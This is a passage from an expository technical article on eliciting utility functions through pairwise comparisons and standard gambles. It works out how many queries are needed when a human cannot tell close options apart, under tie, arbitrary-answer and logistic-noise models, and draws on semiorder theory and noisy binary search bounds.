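# Eliciting a utility function from coarse human comparisons, and what the coarseness costs in questions

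## What is elicitation by comparisons, and how many questions would a perfectly precise human need?

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person values by asking them questions. In its simplest form, every question, or *query*, is a comparison. A *learner*, usually a computer program, shows a *human* two options, and the human picks the better one. The learner uses the answers to estimate a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. By convention, the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Software that plans a journey or recommends a medical treatment needs something like a utility function, because its makers cannot know beforehand how a particular user weighs price against comfort, or a longer life against a harsh therapy. Developers of AI systems also rely on comparisons. People judge pairs of outputs, and a *reward model*, a learned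 function that scores outputs, turns those judgements into a training signal.

Comparisons are popular because most people can say which of two flats they would rather rent, even though hardly anyone can say that a flat has a utility of 0.73. But each answer carries little information, so the learner may have to ask many questions. *Query complexity* is the number of queries a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, here always in the worst case. It depends on the human as well as the learner, because people cannot reliably tell apart options that are close in value. The natural baseline for measuring the effect of this limitation is a perfectly precise human, who knows which of two options is better, however small the difference, and always answers truthfully.

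### From an order to a scale

Suppose that every query compares two sure outcomes. A perfectly precise human's answers are then complete (for any two options, at least one is as good as the other) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that preferences over a finite set of options have these two properties exactly when some utility function represents them, meaning that the better option always has the higher number. But the function is only *ordinal*, which means that any other assignment of numbers that keeps the same order represents the answers equally well. No further comparison of sure outcomes can distinguish between the two.

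Knowing only the order of someone's preferences over outcomes is not enough to choose under risk. In the encyclopedia's example, one fifty-fifty gamble is over outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is over outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better. The human's answers fit both sets of numbers equally well.

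The same gap shows up as error in the learned utilities. If the learner knows only how three outcomes are ranked, the middle one could have a utility of 0.02 or 0.98. The safest guess is 0.5, which can be wrong by almost 0.5. More outcomes do not help, because eight intermediate outcomes in a known order could all have utilities near 0, or all near 1.

A *lottery* here is an option that yields one outcome with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, proposed measuring how good an intermediate outcome is by finding the lottery that a person considers exactly as good. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes a holiday in Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff.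 If they find the two options equally good when that chance is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4.

A single choice involving a fifty-fifty lottery can show which of two differences in utility is larger, which no comparison of sure outcomes can do. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff must give Bangkok a utility above 1/2, so the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff.

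This reasoning assumes that people value a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as though maximising expected utility. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for every intermediate outcome, some mixture of a worse and a better one is exactly as good. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. The resulting utility function is *cardinal*, meaning that it gives the relative sizes of differences as well as the order. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, so the scale can be changed only by multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant. For example, the rule u′ = 4u +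 1 moves Amsterdam from 0 to 1, Bangkok from 0.75 to 4 and Cardiff from 1 to 5.

Fixing the ends at 0 and 1 therefore loses nothing when we consider only one person, but it does not make two people's utilities comparable. Two travellers who both put Bangkok at 3/4 may differ greatly in how much the choice of holiday matters to them. One may dream of going to Cardiff, while the other may see it as the least bad of three poor holidays.

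### The standard gamble

It is hard for someone to state the exact p at which two options are equal, so decision analysts usually offer a series of simple choices, each with a stated p. In each query, called a *standard gamble*, the human chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise. The lottery's two outcomes are the *anchors*, and their utilities must already be known. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier use the best and worst outcomes overall, which have utilities 1 and 0 by convention, so the lottery's expected utility is p. If the human prefers the sure outcome, its utility is greater than p; if not, it is at most p.

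Each answer thus cuts the range of possible utilities at a point the learner chooses. An obvious choice is the middle, and cutting there each time is called *bisection*. Suppose the sure outcome has a true utility of 0.37, which the learner does not know.

| Query | Chance p of the best outcome | The human prefers | The utility lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | the lottery | 0 and 0.5 |
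| 2 | 0.25 | the sure outcome | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | the lottery | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | the sure outcome | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | the sure outcome | 0.34375 and 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.359375 | the sure outcome | 0.359375 and 0.375 |

After six queries the learner estimates the utility as the midpoint of the remaining interval, about 0.367, which happens to be within 0.003 of the truth. For any true utility, the error would be at most 1/128, or about 0.008, which is half the width of that interval.

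### Counting the questions

Let the *target error* ε be the largest error in the learned utilities that the learner is willing to accept. Bisection begins with an interval of width 1 and halves it at each query, so after q queries the width is 1/2^q and the midpoint is off by at most half of that. The learner can stop once 1/2^(q+1) ≤ ε, which means that

q = log2(1/(2ε)), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 this is log2(50) ≈ 5.64, hence six queries.

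If the learner knows nothing about ten outcomes, it must first find the best and worst to use as anchors. Thirteen comparisons of sure outcomes are enough. The learner splits the ten into pairs and compares the two outcomes in each pair, which takes five queries. The best outcome must be among the five winners and the worst among the five losers, and finding each takes four more queries. The remaining eight outcomes need six standard gambles each, or 48 queries, for a total of 13 + 48 = 61.

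For n outcomes, with n even, the same plan takes 3n/2 − 2 comparisons to find the best and worst outcomes, then n − 2 runs of bisection. With a perfectly precise human, the total grows in proportion to the number of outcomes but only slowly with accuracy. Halving the target error ε takes one extra query per intermediate outcome. In the ten-outcome case, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the total from 61 queries to 85, and reducing it to 0.0001 raises the total to 117.

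For a single outcome, no learner can do better than bisection. Five yes-or-no answers can come out in 2^5 = 32 different ways, and the learner's final estimate depends only on those answers, so it has at most 32 different estimates to give. Each estimate is good enough for true utilities within 0.01 on either side of it, an interval of width 0.02. Together the 32 intervals cover at most 0.64 of the scale from 0 to 1, and a true utility in the uncovered part leads to an error that is too large. Six answers allow 64 estimates, whose intervals have a total width of 1.28, enough to cover the whole scale. The argument doesn't depend on where the learner puts its cuts, or even on the queries being gambles. It holds for any plan of yes-or-no questions, including plans that choose each question based on the earlier answers.

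The thirteen opening comparisons are the fewest that can guarantee finding the best and worst outcomes. The learner must see every outcome except the best lose at least once, and every outcome except the worst win at least once, which makes eighteen facts. A comparison between two outcomes that have not yet appeared in any comparison supplies two of these facts, and there can be at most five such comparisons, supplying ten facts. With unlucky answers, every other comparison supplies at most one, so the remaining eight facts take at least eight more comparisons.

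The 61-question plan is slightly inefficient. The opening comparisons reveal some of the order among the middle outcomes, which plain bisection ignores, and rounding 5.64 up to 6 wastes a fraction of a question for each of the eight middle outcomes. The same kind of count gives a lower bound for any plan. There are 90 ways to name a best and a worst outcome out of ten, and each of the other eight needs at least 50 separate estimates, so a plan must allow for at least 90 · 50^8 different sets of answers. That takes at least 52 yes-or-no questions, so no plan could save more than nine of the 61.

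The count of 61 questions is for a utility function that can be used for decisions not yet known. A learner that has to make only one decision may need far fewer. Wang and Boutilier address this problem. They measure a decision by its *regret*, the expected utility it gives up compared with the best decision available. Their system recommends the decision with the smallest worst-case regret across all utility functions that fit the answers so far, and it stops asking questions once that regret is low enough. Consider a patient who must choose between living with an illness and an operation that has an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. One standard gamble at p = 0.8 settles the matter because it is the same choice. If the patient prefers the operation, it doesn't matter whether life with the illness has a utility of 0.3 or 0.6.

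### Why the recipe fails with real people

The method is to list the outcomes, sort them from worst to best, and then run standard gambles on everything in between. The full sort can be skipped, because the gambles need only the worst and best outcomes and will place all the others on the scale. For a thousand outcomes, sorting takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, whereas finding the worst and best takes 1,498. Even without the full sort, the method needs 7,486 queries in total at ε = 0.01, which is about 21 hours of steady answering at ten seconds a query.

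Listing the outcomes is a more serious obstacle. Nobody can write down every outcome that matters to a person, let alone to everybody, and the best one may be something no one has thought of yet. The best and worst outcomes cause particular trouble because every gamble refers to them. If an outcome better than the supposed best turns up later, the learner must rescale all its utilities.

People also choose between lotteries in ways that violate expected utility. In the Allais paradox, many people give certainty extra weight that no utility function over the outcomes can reproduce. Every standard gamble query has a certain outcome on one side, so this extra weight tends to push the learned utilities upwards.

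The procedure cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the outcome has a utility of 0.37 and the human mistakenly chooses it over an even chance of the best outcome on the first query, the learner places the utility between 0.5 and 1. The human then answers the other five queries correctly, preferring the lottery each time, and the learner settles on about 0.508. The error is nearly 0.14, more than ten times the target. A learner might take the five identical answers as a sign of a mistake and recheck the first, but plain bisection never does. Standard sorting algorithms have the same weakness because they also treat each answer as final.

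A learner can guard against slips of attention by asking again, but a more serious problem is that humans can't reliably answer some queries. The third query in the table above compares a fortnight in Bangkok, with a utility of 0.37, to a 37.5% chance of a fortnight in Cardiff, a lottery worth 0.375. A perfectly precise human would know which is better, but a real one very likely would not.

### Resolution, and three models of a coarse answer

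The *resolution* δ is the smallest difference in utility that the human can reliably notice. Like all utilities here, it is a share of the range from worst to best, so δ = 0.05 means that the human may not notice differences smaller than a twentieth of that range.

The resolution δ and the target error ε are easy to confuse because both are small numbers on the same scale. The learner chooses ε according to what the utilities are for, whereas δ is a fixed property of the human that depends on how well he or she knows the options and how carefully he or she looks at them. The learner may ask for an error well above the resolution, but asking for one well below it causes problems.

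Exact results also require a model of what the human does when the difference is too small. Three models are common, and they lead to different conclusions. Below, d is the difference u(a) − u(b) between options a and b.

In the *reported-tie model*, the human says "about equal" when d is between −δ and δ, inclusive, and otherwise correctly names the better option. Even a tie is informative, because the learner can infer from it that the two utilities differ by at most δ.

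Many studies do not allow ties. In the format that psychologists call two-alternative forced choice, respondents must choose one option on every trial and may not express indifference (Regenwetter, 2010). The *arbitrary-answer model* describes the least helpful human who could take such a test. When the difference is greater than δ, the human chooses correctly. When it is δ or less, the choice may be anything: random, habitual, the option on the left, or whatever would mislead the learner most. A guarantee that holds under this model holds however the human resolves close cases, so the model suits worst-case proofs.

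The *random-answer model* has no sharp threshold. The human errs at random, and more often the smaller the difference. Its usual form is logistic:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))/s)),

where s is the noise scale. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that the human perceives each utility with some independent, bell-shaped noise and picks whichever seems higher at that moment; the logistic curve is a close and more convenient approximation to the result. With s = 0.05, two equal options get even odds. A difference of 0.05 yields the right answer about 73% of the time, a difference of 0.1 about 88%, and a difference of 0.2 about 98%. Under this model δ has a value only once someone has decided what "reliably" means. If it means being right three times in four, then δ = s · ln 3, or about 0.055 here. If it means nineteen times in twenty, δ = s · ln 19, which is nearly 0.15.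 The same human has a different resolution under each standard, so a figure for δ means little unless the standard comes with it.

The options in the third query of the table differ by 0.005. Suppose δ = 0.05 for the two models that have a threshold and s = 0.05 for the one that does not. The first human says "about equal". The second may pick either option, and may keep picking it however often the learner asks. The third picks the lottery with a probability of about 52.5%, and a learner could in principle detect this slight lean by repeating the question enough times.

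### "About equal" is not transitive

Reported ties behave differently from exact equality, and economists were slow to build this into their theories. In the standard theory, indifference means exact equality of utility. It is therefore transitive, meaning that if a is exactly as good as b, and b as c, then a is exactly as good as c. Such a theory requires people to discriminate utility perfectly, and Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, took up the objection that they do not. He set out axioms for the *semiorder*, a kind of preference in which indifference need not be transitive.

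Under the reported-tie model, a person can correctly report that two items each tie with a third but not with each other. Suppose three flats differ only in the walk to the station, which takes 20, 16 and 12 minutes, and have utilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58. The tenant has a resolution of 0.05, so the tenant calls the first and second flats about equal, because their utilities differ by 0.04, and says the same of the second and third. But the first and third differ by 0.08, so the tenant prefers the third, which has the shorter walk.

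*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's own example, which uses a longer chain. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups, whose sugar content rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker cannot tell any cup from the next, and so is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

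The answers are still far from lawless. Write w ≻ x for "the human says that w is better than x". In the definition that Suzuki takes from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, a semiorder satisfies three conditions:

- No option is better than itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any further option z, either w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

The last condition holds because if w visibly beats x and x visibly beats y, then w and y are more than two resolutions apart, so no fourth option can be within one resolution of both. The second holds because whichever of w and y has the higher utility must also visibly beat the option that the other one beat.

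Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options and any positive δ, a pattern of answers is a semiorder exactly when some utility function u exists such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. So every human in the reported-tie model produces a semiorder, and every finite semiorder could have come from such a human. Because the theorem holds for any positive δ, a pattern of ties among sure outcomes does not by itself determine the size of the resolution. Doubling δ and every utility leaves the human's answers unchanged. Once the ends of the utility scale are fixed at 0 and 1, the pattern does limit δ (a chain of three visibly different options rules out a δ of 0.5 or more), but many values still fit.

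Intransitive ties can also lose the human money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the *money pump*, an old argument for transitivity that assumes people will gladly swap what they have for anything they consider at least as good. Starting with the flat twelve minutes from the station, the tenant swaps it for the sixteen-minute flat, and then swaps that for the twenty-minute one, seeing no difference either time. But the tenant can see that the twenty-minute flat is worse than the original, and pays to get the original back. The argument is normally used to show that a person's preferences are irrational. Here the underlying utilities are consistent, and the loss comes entirely from treating "I cannot see a difference" as though it meant "there is no difference". A learner that treats a reported tie as exact equality makes the same mistake, and its error can grow to any size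 over a long chain of ties.

A constant δ is a simplification. Luce used just noticeable difference functions, which give the smallest change a person can notice at each level of utility, and he examined their form in detail for risky options whose utility is linear in the probabilities. The standard gamble compares options of this kind. If people discriminate more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, how much a learner can trust an answer depends on the p used in the question.

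## What changes when small differences cannot be told apart?

Suppose again that an outcome has a utility of 0.37, but the human now has a resolution of δ = 0.05. In any standard gamble with p between 0.32 and 0.42, the human cannot tell which side is better. A perfectly precise human needed six questions to place this outcome to within 0.01. How many questions a coarser human needs, and whether any number is enough, depends on whether they admit that the options in that range look alike, pick one anyway, or waver at random.

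### When the human can say "about equal"

In the reported-tie model, the human prefers the sure outcome when p is below 0.32, answers "about equal" when p is from 0.32 to 0.42, and prefers the lottery when p is above 0.42. In general, the band of ties runs from u − δ to u + δ, so the learner can find u by locating the band's two edges and taking their midpoint.

Bisection finds each edge in as many questions as it needs to find a precise human's utility. For the lower edge, the learner treats "about equal" and "lottery" as the same answer and looks for the p at which the human stops preferring the sure outcome. For the upper edge, it groups "about equal" with "sure outcome". If each edge is off by at most ε, so is their midpoint, so finding the midpoint to within ε takes twice as many questions as for a precise human, or 12 at ε = 0.01.

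Some of the 12 gambles are duplicates. In the example, both searches use the gambles at p = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and they diverge only after the third answer, which is a tie. Three more gambles place the lower edge between 0.313 and 0.328, and another three place the upper edge between 0.406 and 0.422. The midpoint of the two estimated edges is about 0.367, the same estimate the precise human's answers gave, but reaching it takes nine questions instead of six. Both searches always start with the same gamble, so the learner never needs more than 11 different ones.

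The target error can be far below the resolution. With δ still at 0.05, 18 questions bring the error down to 0.001, because the learner can vary p as finely as it likes and the human's answer changes at an exact value of p. The search also measures the resolution, which is half the width of the band (the estimate in the example is 0.047). The learner could not measure this from ties among sure outcomes. Once it has measured δ on one outcome, and if it can assume δ is the same everywhere, it has to find only one edge of the band for each later outcome and needs no more questions than it would with a precise human.

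Scott and Suppes proved their theorem for finite sets of options, but gambles with every possible p form a continuum. *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (2018) gives axioms for semiorders over lotteries, analogous to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for exact preferences. Fishburn had noted in 1968 that finding such axioms was an open problem.

This analysis assumes that the "about equal" range has sharp edges, but real edges are probably blurred. At p = 0.33, the human in the example may say "about equal" on Monday and prefer the sure outcome on Tuesday. A single wrong answer makes bisection permanently discard the half that contains the edge. The learner then has to search for each edge despite random errors, and the logarithmic question count no longer applies.

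For the midpoint of the band to equal u, the edges must also lie equally far from u. Suppose u is 0.37 and the human calls the options about equal when p is up to 0.08 below u, but only up to 0.02 above it. The band then runs from 0.29 to 0.39, and its midpoint is 0.34, which is 0.03 too low however precisely the learner locates the edges. The learner can't detect this error from the answers, because a human with a utility of 0.34 and edges equally far from it would produce the same band.

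In 1860 Gustav Fechner was already recording whether people found one weight lighter than another, heavier or equal. He counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong, which assumes that doubt leans neither way. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, argue that such responses mix what a person perceives with how the person decides and with habits of responding. They model the three separately and warn that some response formats make them impossible to separate. A tie band therefore reflects a person's willingness to commit as well as their ability to tell the options apart. A narrower or wider band does no harm as long as it stays centred on u, but a response habit that favours one side shifts the learner's estimate.

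Near the ends of the scale, part of the band is cut off. An outcome with a utility of 0.03 should have a band from −0.02 to 0.08, but no lottery has a p below 0, so the learner sees ties only from 0 to 0.08 and takes the midpoint, 0.04, as the utility. The error grows as the outcome gets worse and reaches δ/2 = 0.025 for an outcome as bad as the worst one. If the learner has measured δ elsewhere on the scale, it can subtract δ = 0.05 from the upper edge instead, which gives 0.03.

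### When the human must choose

If the human cannot declare a tie, and we assume nothing about how they settle close cases, choosing the sure outcome proves only that u is at least p − δ, rather than above p, as before. If u were any lower, the lottery would be better by more than δ, and the human would have recognised that. Similarly, choosing the lottery proves only that u is at most p + δ.

If the learner knows that u lies in an interval of width w and asks about the middle, it must keep half the interval plus a margin of δ on the far side of the cut. The new width is w/2 + δ. Starting from 1 with δ = 0.05, the widths are 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156, 0.128, 0.114 and so on. After q questions the width is

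w = 2δ + (1 − 2δ)/2^q,

which tends to 2δ, or 0.1, and never falls below it. The guaranteed error of the midpoint is half the width, so it tends to δ. For a target error above δ, the learner needs log2((1 − 2δ)/(2(ε − δ))) questions, rounded up. That is 4 questions for ε = 0.1, 6 for 0.06 and 9 for 0.051.

Choosing the gambles more cleverly would not help. Suppose one person gives an outcome a utility of 0.32 and takes the sure outcome whenever in doubt, while another gives it 0.42 and takes the lottery whenever in doubt. Both prefer the sure outcome for every p below 0.37 and the lottery for every p above it. (At exactly 0.37 the model allows either answer, so assume they agree.) The learner has to give both people the same estimate, which is off by at least 0.05 for one of them because their utilities are 0.1 apart.

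The construction works for any two utilities at most 2δ apart. Let c be the point halfway between them, and suppose both people answer as though their utility were c. Each answers wrongly only when p lies between c and their own utility. In those cases p is within δ of their utility, so the model permits the mistake. No number of standard gambles can therefore bring the guaranteed error below δ. This *error floor* applies to every question that compares the outcome with a lottery of known utility, but not to questions that enlarge the difference before the human judges it.

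Ordinary bisection, which treats every answer as correct, comes almost as close to the floor. If it ends with the interval from a to b, the human preferred the sure outcome at a and the lottery at b, so u lies at most δ outside the interval. After six questions the interval is 1/64 wide and the estimate is off by at most 0.058, compared with 0.057 for the learner that keeps a margin. The learner can therefore get near the floor without knowing δ, though it needs δ to state how near it is. Unlike slips of attention, mistakes that occur only in close cases add at most δ to the error, however early they come.

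Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2018) analyse the same model in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, but for ranking options by pairwise comparison. They prove their error limit in the same way, using answers that fit several different sets of values. They had sporting contests in mind as well as human judgement. A biased referee or an unforeseen event can decide a match between near-equals, so the result may not be truly random.

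For physical stimuli such as weights, the smallest noticeable difference grows with intensity, and Ajtai and colleagues obtain a constant δ by measuring intensity on a logarithmic scale. Utilities cannot be rescaled this way, because the gambles fix the scale except for its zero and unit, and stretching one part of it to even out δ would make the expected utilities wrong. In utility learning, a constant δ is therefore a real assumption about the human, whereas in ranking it is partly a choice of scale.

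The floor describes the worst case, and the answers of a person who has to choose may be much more helpful than that. Suppose the human tosses a fair coin whenever the difference is at most δ and otherwise always answers correctly. If the learner asks about each gamble eight times, any disagreement among the answers reveals a tie, and the chance of missing a tie is 1/128. This recovers the missing "about equal" answer, so the learner can look for the edges of the band as before, with at most 96 questions at ε = 0.01. A fixed habit is harder to detect. Someone who always takes the sure outcome when in doubt switches at 0.42 every time, instead of at 0.37.

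### When the errors are random

Suppose instead that the human follows the logistic formula, and that the learner knows the noise scale s. The learner puts one gamble m times and notes the share f of the answers that favour the sure outcome. When u equals p, the expected share is one half. Near that point the logistic curve rises at a rate of 1/(4s), which is 5 when s = 0.05, so an extra 0.01 of utility raises the share by about five percentage points. Solving the formula for the utility gives the estimate

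û = p + s · ln(f/(1 − f)).

If 47 out of 100 answers favour the sure outcome at p = 0.375, the estimate is 0.375 + 0.05 · ln(47/53), or about 0.369.

The share itself is uncertain. With m independent answers near fifty-fifty, its standard deviation is 1/(2√m). Dividing by the slope of the curve turns this into an error in utility:

standard error = (1/(2√m)) / (1/(4s)) = 2s/√m.

With s = 0.05, the learner needs 100 answers for a standard error of 0.01 and 400 for one of 0.005. Halving the standard error always quadruples the number of answers. Roughly a third of estimates miss by more than one standard error, so to be within 0.01 nineteen times in twenty, the learner needs about 384 answers.

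This model sets no lower limit on the differences that repeated questions can detect. This human's resolution was nearly 0.15 by the nineteen-in-twenty standard, yet 100 answers locate the utility to within about 0.01. Even when a difference is small, each answer is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so enough answers reveal it.

The learner gets the most information from the gambles that the human finds hardest. The information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the sure outcome, and this product is largest at the tie. With s = 0.05, a gamble 0.05 away from the tie gives 79% as much information as one at the tie. This falls to 42% at a distance of 0.1 and 7% at 0.2, although the human almost always answers correctly at 0.2. So the learner should begin with a rough search, repeating each distant gamble only the few times needed to settle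 it, and ask most of its questions close to the tie.

This advantage depends on choosing the questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) first studies a learner that cannot choose its pairs. If the pairs it receives are so close that the answers are nearly random, the number of answers needed just to predict preferences grows exponentially in 1/ε. The paper also shows that a learner that can choose its pairs can recover the utility function efficiently, even from noisy answers.

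In practice the learner has to estimate s. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate it together with the utility function by finding the combination that makes the observed choices between lotteries most probable. They also make the usual economic assumptions about money, for example that more is better and that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Answers to gambles at the tie split evenly whatever the value of s, so they can't be used to estimate it. The learner needs some gambles further from the tie, where it can see how quickly the human's answers become consistent.

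A learner can settle a comparison without assuming the logistic formula by repeating the question and taking the majority answer, as long as the human picks the better option more than half the time. For a gamble 0.01 away from the tie, this human answers correctly with probability 0.55. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can fall from its expected value, guarantees that the majority of m answers is correct with 95% confidence once exp(−2m · 0.05²) falls to 0.05, which takes about 600 repeats. This bound is conservative, and an exact calculation gives about 270.

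The formula would not reduce the number of answers needed for this verdict, because û exceeds p exactly when more than half the answers favour the sure outcome. It does let the learner estimate how far p is from u and work out in advance how many answers to collect. Without it, a learner that sees an even split after 200 answers cannot tell whether p is very close to u or the human is very noisy.

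Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, give a rule for when to stop repeating a question. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over where the tie lies on the scale and asks about the point with half the probability on each side. It repeats that question, adding one to a score for each answer that points to one side and subtracting one for each that points to the other. Once the score is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance, the learner shifts probability towards the side the answers favoured and asks about the new halfway point.

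The belief converges on the tie exponentially fast in the number of different points asked about, but the number of repeats needed at each point grows roughly with the inverse square of the lean. The error after T answers therefore shrinks only a little more slowly than 1/√T. If the learner asks exactly at the tie, the score may never become decisive, and the learner cannot tell this from a test that is merely long. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, also use the answers in each batch to estimate how reliable the majority is at that point, and they weight the update accordingly.

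### Known limits for noisy binary search

Computer scientists study the same task as *noisy binary search*, in which a learner looks for one position among n by asking yes-or-no questions whose answers are sometimes wrong. With a target error of 0.01, the utility scale has 50 positions, each 0.02 wide. The number of questions needed depends mainly on whether the error rate is the same everywhere or rises towards one half near the position sought.

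If a human answers wrongly at a constant rate, the number of questions still grows only logarithmically with the number of positions, n. When every answer is wrong with probability r, it carries 1 − H(r) bits of information, where H(r) = −r log2 r − (1 − r) log2(1 − r). For r = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes a strategy that takes log2(n)/(1 − H(r)) questions, plus smaller terms for the desired confidence. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound that holds for randomised strategies too, even when every position is equally likely. A formula that Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, credit to Burnashev and Zigangirov gives an average of about 25 answers for 50 positions, r = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Making the result ten times as accurate adds only six or seven answers.

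The search gets harder when errors come from the options being close in value. Karp and Kleinberg introduced a version with n coins, each with an unknown probability of heads, arranged in order of increasing probability. The learner wants to find where the probability crosses a target, to within a tolerance g. For a utility, the coins are gambles in order of p, heads means that the human prefers the gamble, and the target is one half. They proved that the number of tosses needed is proportional to log(n)/g², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

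Gretta and Price worked out the constant. For our human, a utility error of 0.01 corresponds to g = 0.05, and the leading term of their bound is about 780 answers before any allowance for confidence. This is more than the 100 or 384 above because their result assumes no formula and covers a human whose every answer is close to a coin toss, even at p = 0 or p = 1. A logistic human answers distant gambles almost perfectly, so finding the right neighbourhood takes few questions and the factor of log(n) disappears.

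Gretta and Price also found that simply repeating each question and taking the majority answer works well compared with other methods when there are few positions to search. Karp and Kleinberg's two methods are better in theory, but their constants are so large that the better of them outperforms repetition only above about 10 to the power 10^11 positions. Gretta and Price's method outperforms it from around a thousand. Someone eliciting utilities to within 0.01 has only 50 positions, and so loses little by using repetition.

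The inverse-square law does not depend on the method. Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, summarise how the best possible error depends on the shape of the choice curve near the tie. If the probability departs from one half in proportion to the distance raised to the power k − 1, the error after T answers shrinks as T^(−1/(2k−2)), up to logarithmic factors. The logistic curve is straight near its centre, so k = 2 and the error shrinks as 1/√T. For a flatter curve with k = 3, the error shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many answers. If the rate of wrong answers stays constant right up to the tie, k = 1 and the error shrinks exponentially again.

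*Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) traces the lower bound to Castro and Nowak and rederives it for any strategy that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Such adaptive questioning makes bisection fast with a precise human, but it does not remove the square. When both the number of positions and the lean depend on the accuracy, their effects on the number of questions multiply. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) proves that M positions, each with a lean of 1/(8M), require on the order of M² log M answers.

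### Why asking again may not help

Every question count for random answers is valid only if errors are independent across repeats of a question. But a person who remembers their last answer will usually repeat it, and someone who misunderstands a 37.5% chance, or is unduly drawn to certainty, will make the same mistake every time.

Suppose the human perceives the outcome as 0.03 better than it is every time this question comes up, in addition to the usual random noise. The answers then split evenly at p = 0.40 instead of 0.37. A hundred answers give an estimate near 0.40 with a standard error of 0.01. Ten thousand answers reduce the standard error to 0.001, but the estimate is still about 0.03 too high.

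If the persistent part of the error varies from outcome to outcome with standard deviation b, the typical error after m answers is

√(b² + 4s²/m).

With b = 0.03 and s = 0.05, this is about 0.042 after 11 answers, 0.032 after 100, and never less than 0.03. By the eleventh answer, half of the remaining variance cannot be reduced by repeating the question.

The proof in *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* covers the extreme case, in which repeating a question gives no new information. It stores random answers in a table, so a learner that has already looked up an entry has to move to a fresh row. Asking a person the same question again helps only to the extent that it produces a new random draw, as a fresh row does. If the person's mistakes never vary and never occur beyond a distance of δ, the arbitrary-answer model applies, and the floor at δ holds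 again.

A learner cannot tell from the consistency of people's choices whether all of their error will average out. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again decide as they did before about 75% to 85% of the time. The changes of mind show that some of the error is fresh each time and will average out, but not how much stays the same, because a mistake that a person makes every time looks exactly like a preference.

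### The cost of one outcome, model by model

The table gives the number of answers needed for a single outcome, with δ = 0.05 for the models with a threshold and s = 0.05 for random answers. The reported-tie column counts the two edge searches separately and assumes that the edges are sharp, symmetric and inside the scale. The last two columns assume a known s and independent errors. They also leave out the rough search that brings the learner near the tie, an omission that matters mainly in the top rows.

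| Target error ε | Precise human | Reported ties | Arbitrary answers | Random answers, standard error of ε | Random answers, within ε 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.051 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 10 | impossible | 25 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 12 | impossible | 100 | 384 |
| 0.005 | 7 | 14 | impossible | 400 | 1,540 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 18 | impossible | 10,000 | 38,400 |

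## What does coarse judgement cost when many options must be ranked?

Standard gambles need lotteries that often nobody can offer. A recruiter with a thousand applications, for example, can only show a colleague two at a time and ask which is better. The goal is to rank the candidates, or just to find the best one. Suppose, as in the arbitrary-answer model, that the human must always choose, even between options too close to tell apart.

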